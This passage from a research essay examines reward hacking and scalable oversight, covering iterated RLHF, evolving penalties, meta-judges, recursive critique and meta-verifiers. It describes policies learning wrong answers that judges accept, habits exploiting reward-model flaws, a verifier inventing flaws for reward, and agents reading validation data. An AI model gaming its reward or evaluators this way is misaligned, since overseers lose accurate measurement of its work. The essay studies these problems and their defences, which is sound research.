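Training changes a policy's answers but not its prompts, and the judge's mistakes depend on the answers. Suppose training teaches a policy a style of wrong answer that the judge always accepts, and the policy uses it on 20% of prompts. The judge's pass rate will be 20 points too high on both the validation prompts and new prompts. If the same judge scores both sets, measured meta-overfitting will be close to zero even though the policy has learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts.

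The bound has the same limitation, because it covers only the difference between the judge's verdicts on a sample of prompts and its verdicts on all prompts. Repeated cross-validation and coarse weights don't correct the judge's bias either.

The advice about out-of-fold predictions also applies to reward models. If a developer trains several reward models on a set of human choices and then fits their weights to the same choices, the weights will favour whichever model memorized the most. Fitting the weights to choices that the reward models weren't trained on avoids this.

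Keeping the evaluation fixed and out of the agent's reach should matter at least as much for rewards. The largest problems in the agent experiments appeared when agents scored themselves or could read the validation data. A reinforcement learning policy needs frequent reward feedback, so a developer can't hide the reward's effects in the same way. But the developer can keep a separate audit score out of training and use it only to choose between finished policies.

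That score's errors have to differ from the training reward's. Hambardzumyan and colleagues gained little from a second validation set because both sets had the same kind of sampling error. A second judge that shares the first one's weaknesses would add as little, but human ratings of a few saved versions of the policy could reveal the problem. The sample should include versions from early in training, because the ones with the highest rewards may all exploit the same flaw in the reward.

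## Does correcting the scorer again and again converge or compound error?

A developer who finds that a policy is exploiting its reward can correct the scorer and train again. The correction may introduce new errors, so the developer may have to repeat this many times. Two simple models, meant only as illustrations, show how much the outcomes can differ.

In the first model, each of five levels of evaluation has a 95% chance of keeping the target intact, independently of the others. The chance that all five do so is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, and it drops to about 60% with ten levels. In the second model, each round of correction halves the scorer's existing error and adds a new error of 0.1. Starting from 1, the error falls to 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25 over four rounds. It approaches 0.2, where each round adds as much error as it removes.

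Only the second model gets new information about the target. In the first, each level works only from the level below, so a requirement that one level drops is lost for good. In the second, each round uses information from outside the scorer, such as fresh human judgments, to find where the scorer is wrong, so it can remove errors left by any earlier round. Without that information, the error would never be halved and would grow by 0.1 every round.

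### Retraining on the policy's latest answers

In iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers from the current policy. Developers retrain the reward model on these comparisons, optimize the policy again, and repeat the process. The retraining data therefore includes examples of whatever the policy has learned to exploit.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of this process with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human annotators. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each round, the gold model compared pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. The researchers varied three choices.

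| Choice | Options | Result by the fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for training the reward model | Latest round only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything so far | Using everything worked best |
| Reward for the policy | Latest reward model, the mean or minimum of all the models so far, or a model with averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models; the mean and minimum improved a lot with larger ones |
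| Starting policy | The original policy, the previous round's policy, or a blend | Restarting from the original was most robust |

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original stayed above zero even at high divergences. Using all the comparisons helped most between 50 and 200 nats. For most methods, the gains became small after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four rounds with every method tested.

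By the fourth round, the reward model trained on comparisons from every round had four times as many as in the first, so some of its advantage may come from having more data. But the version trained only on the latest comparisons also avoided the collapse, with no more data than in the first round. Fresh comparisons of the policy's current answers therefore seem to help even when the amount of data stays the same.

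A better reward model didn't always fix an overoptimized policy. When each round continued from the previous policy, the average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. The policy's answers had become less varied, which left training with fewer alternatives to reinforce. Starting from a blend of earlier policies led to steady improvement on average, but the most overoptimized runs still didn't recover.

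### How the results compare with the prediction

Gao and colleagues had used their reinforcement learning curve to predict what iteration would achieve. They assumed that k rounds each move the policy a distance of d/k, that these distances add up, and that α and β stay the same. Each round then adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to the gold score, for a total of

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

At a given distance, k rounds of iteration therefore add a total of βd log k. The second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd, which resembles the diminishing gains that Wolf and colleagues found. Iteration doesn't change the α term in the formula, so it shouldn't reduce the regressional errors that Gao and colleagues associate with that term.

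The formula also implies that k rounds would multiply the best achievable score by k, because each round could stop at its own peak and the gains would add up. Wolf and colleagues found nothing close to a k-fold gain. The formula describes a policy that continues from one round to the next, which did worst in their experiment. It doesn't cover their best method, which restarted the policy each round.

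The prediction may still hold for short rounds. Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps per round with a very weak KL penalty, which was long enough to overoptimize. α and β are unlikely to stay the same after that. A developer who stopped each round before its peak might do better by continuing.

Repeatedly correcting the scorer may not converge at all. A reward model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the answers it leads the policy to write would leave it unchanged. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem that guarantees convergence to such a model under certain conditions. PPO can violate one of them, which is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers.

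Suppose each correction changes the policy's answers enough to require another correction s times as large. The corrections shrink towards zero if s is 0.5, but if s is 1.2 they keep growing, even with fresh data in every round.

Even a stable reward model would be only as good as its labels. If human annotators consistently preferred longer answers, repeated correction could converge on that preference.

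### Penalties written while the policy trains

Developers can also correct the reward without retraining the reward model. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, had a language model look for bad habits during training. Every five steps, the model read 32 of the policy's recent answers, along with their scores and whether training was reinforcing them. It could then write one new penalty for a pattern that the reward model seemed to favour. A judge checked every answer against the current list, and

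reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

A penalty was dropped from the list once none of the sampled answers triggered it.

In tests of this method, Dynalize, a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters trained for 200 steps on counselling conversations or short stories. Separate benchmarks, MindEval for counselling and EQ-Bench for writing, measured quality.

| Task | Reward | Best score | Average late in training | Final score |
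|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 |
| Writing | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 |
| Writing | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised the peak in both tasks and reduced the decline from best to final score by about 60%. The language model GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the counselling benchmark, so its biases could have inflated the result. But the gap was similar when Kimi-K3 was the judge instead, with late scores averaging 3.59 without penalties and 4.05 with them.

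The penalties bring in information that the reward model lacked. Without them, the share of counselling replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every story came to include the word "galactic". A reward model that scores one answer at a time can't detect that a harmless phrase is appearing everywhere, but a model that reads 32 answers together can. That second model also determines which habits count as bad, so it will miss any flaw it doesn't recognize. It can act only after a habit has appeared, so the "Okay" replies spread as they had without penalties until a penalty covered them.

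Baldo and colleagues then used the same discoveries to retrain the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000. Each new pair matched a highly rated answer that triggered no penalties with one that triggered at least one. The reward model's test accuracy barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained a policy against the new reward model, the policy's score kept rising while its counselling quality rose and then fell, as before. Most of the penalties Dynalize discovered this time differed from the earlier ones, which suggests that retraining had fixed some flaws and left others to exploit.

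This was a single round of retraining on pairs that included no new human judgments. The old reward model selected the preferred answers, and the penalties identified the rejected ones. Wolf and colleagues' reward models received new gold labels every round, so the two results are compatible. Dynalize could keep adjusting to new habits, whereas the retrained reward model was fixed once training began.

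### A judge whose criteria change with the policy

*RubricEM* (Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) changes the judge's criteria and the policy together, while the judge's own parameters stay fixed. The policy is an 8-billion-parameter research agent that plans, searches, reviews its evidence and writes a report. For each question, the judge compares several of the agent's attempts and writes criteria for each of these four stages. It keeps criteria that separate better attempts from worse ones and drops those that no longer do.

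The agent also learns to write reflections on its past attempts and can consult them in later ones. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on four research benchmarks from 49.2 to 55.5. In shorter runs, using either the criteria for each stage or the reflections worked better than a version whose judge updated criteria only for the final answer, and using both worked best.

Every version in that comparison had changing criteria, so the experiment doesn't show how much the changes themselves helped. Comparing attempts can also miss flaws they all share. If every attempt contains the same kind of misleading citation, a criterion against it won't distinguish between them and could be dropped as uninformative. RubricEM's permanent criteria for the final answer give it some protection from this. Dynalize keeps a penalty for as long as sampled answers trigger it, so a flaw shared by every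 answer stays on its list once discovered.

### Evaluators that help to train evaluators

The idea of building evaluators in levels predates these methods. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed *recursive reward modelling* for tasks that people can't easily judge on their own. A person trains a first agent on a simple task, then uses that agent to help evaluate a second agent on a harder one. The second agent can help evaluate a third, and so on.

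One of their examples is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading and judging whole novels would take a person too long, so other agents summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. The person uses this help to score the novel. Each helper has a narrower task than writing a novel, and people train the helpers with reward models too.

The proposal assumes that evaluating a result is often easier than producing it. This is clearly true of some mathematical problems, such as finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once. Finding one can take an enormous search, but checking a proposed trip is quick. The helpers also have to cover every important aspect of the task. If none of them checks whether the plot makes sense, the writing agent could learn to neglect the plot.

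Leike and colleagues left open whether one agent's mistakes would lead to larger ones in the next or whether training could dampen them, the two possibilities that the simple models describe. In their scheme, a person gives feedback at every level, which could supply the new information needed to dampen mistakes. But that person relies more on the helpers as the tasks get harder.

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), no person corrected the scorer. One model, Llama-3-8B, wrote answers, judged them and then compared its own judgments as a *meta-judge*. It was trained to write using the preferred answers and to judge using the preferred judgments. After four rounds, its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark had risen from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% without the meta-judge.

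The meta-judge seems to have helped, but the reason is unclear. The model trained on its meta-judgments only in the first two rounds, yet its lead over the version without a meta-judge grew from 0.6 points after the third round to 4.0 after the fourth. The meta-judge in this experiment had the same bias towards length as the judge, although *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes meta-judges as able to identify systematic bias. The researchers had to correct this bias by favouring shorter answers among those with similar scores and discarding pairs in which the preferred judgment was too long.

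### Does another level of critique improve accuracy?

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 32 people and sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some participants answered the questions directly. Others read two answers, criticized them and gave their own answer. At the next level, participants also read two critiques of the original answers, and at the third level they also read critiques of those critiques.

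On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% for direct answers to 82.5%, 90.6% and 93.8% at the first, second and third levels of critique. Some of this gain came from extra effort, since a third-level critique takes about as much work as seven direct answers. A majority vote among seven direct answers scored 85.9%, 7.9 points below third-level critique. The third level improved on the second by only two questions.

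The results were less consistent when people evaluated answers and critiques from Qwen2.5 models on questions that most participants found too hard. The table shows the participants' accuracy.

| Level | Maths, 7B model | Maths, 72B model | English, 7B model | English, 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no AI help | 43.8% | 43.8% | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| Critique of answers | 53.1% | 68.8% | 59.4% | 67.2% |
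| Critique of critiques | 56.3% | 70.3% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| Third level | 54.7% | 65.6% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Reading the model's answers helped people in every case. The second level of critique improved accuracy in three of the four columns, but the third level reduced it in three. With 64 questions per set, each of these changes is at most five questions, so we can't tell from this experiment how many levels are best.

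Language models gained little from criticizing their own answers, and extra levels of critique mostly preserved whatever the first answers agreed on. On questions that Qwen2.5-14B found hard, its critiques were right 98.4% of the time when both answers it examined were right, but only 1.1% of the time when both were wrong. With two further levels of critique, accuracy when both answers were wrong was 1.6% and then 1.3%. When one answer was right and the other wrong, accuracy stayed between 52% and 56%.

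A likely reason for the difference is that people make different mistakes, while copies of one model tend to repeat the same ones. The two models that Wen and colleagues examined in this detail were small and are now old. Newer models can learn to use criticism better. *ReCrit* (2026) trains a model to correct wrong answers after criticism without abandoning right ones. It raised Qwen3.5-4B's average accuracy after criticism from 38.2% to 51.5%, while four other training methods reached at most 41.7%.

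Criticism can also make answers worse if the judge lacks the information it needs. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had a model revise its answers using feedback from a judge that couldn't see the instructions those answers had to follow. The share of requirements satisfied fell from 84% to 70%, and the loss grew with each round. Telling the model to revise without feedback raised the share to 87%, and giving it an accurate list of the failed requirements raised it to 90%.

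Error clearly compounds here, but the case is extreme because the judge didn't see the task at all. In an exploratory test, the judge saw the user's request but not the additional constraints, and its feedback did nearly as much damage. On arithmetic, the loss was small enough to be noise. A more capable judge did not make up for the missing information. In a test of whether claims matched their sources, the best of three judges without the source had a balanced accuracy of 0.587, where 0.5 is chance, while the worst judge with the source reached 0.775.

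### Shared blind spots and easier checks

The main argument against stacking evaluators is that a learned evaluator can't repair another that has the same blind spots. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found evidence of such shared blind spots. In 82 of 83 cases where one kind of judge was wrong with high confidence, the median verdict of three stronger language models was the same wrong answer. Some of the reference labels could be mistaken, which would make the judges' errors look more alike than they are, but the result suggests that a stronger judge is unlikely to catch a weaker one's confident errors.

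The usual reply is that evaluating is easier than producing, and that checking a reported mistake can be easier still. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, built a system for mathematical proofs on this idea. They first trained a verifier to list a proof's flaws and give it a score, with a reward for matching experts' scores. This left a loophole, because the verifier could earn full reward for the right score even if it had invented the flaws. The researchers therefore had experts grade the verifier's analyses and trained a *meta-verifier* on these grades. The verifier's reward became

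reward = correct format × closeness to the expert's score × meta-verifier's grade

The average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier scored proofs as accurately as before. The meta-verifier supplied both the training signal and these grades, so some of the increase could come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier grades highly, whether or not they are better.

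In the last two rounds of training, the system labelled new proofs without human annotators. It generated many analyses of each proof and used the meta-verifier to check any flaws they reported. If each analysis has a 30% chance of finding a real flaw, at least one of eight independent analyses will find it 94% of the time. The meta-verifier then only has to recognize the flaw when an analysis points it out, which is easier than finding it.

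But if every analysis misses a flaw, the system labels the proof correct, and the next verifier learns from that label. The procedure can therefore correct occasional oversights but entrench shared ones. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments, so entrenchment doesn't seem to have been a serious problem within those two rounds.

The argument and the reply therefore concern different errors. A second check can catch an oversight, but correcting a blind spot shared by the scorer and its checker requires outside information. The meta-verifier had such information because its training began with experts' grades of the analyses. *EnGRICH* (2026) similarly trains a meta-critic on a limited set of human critiques, then uses it to grade a reward model's critiques of answers that no person has criticized. The grade depends on whether a critique covers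 the important points and gets them right. The benefit depends on whether the standards people applied to the first set of answers also suit the new ones.
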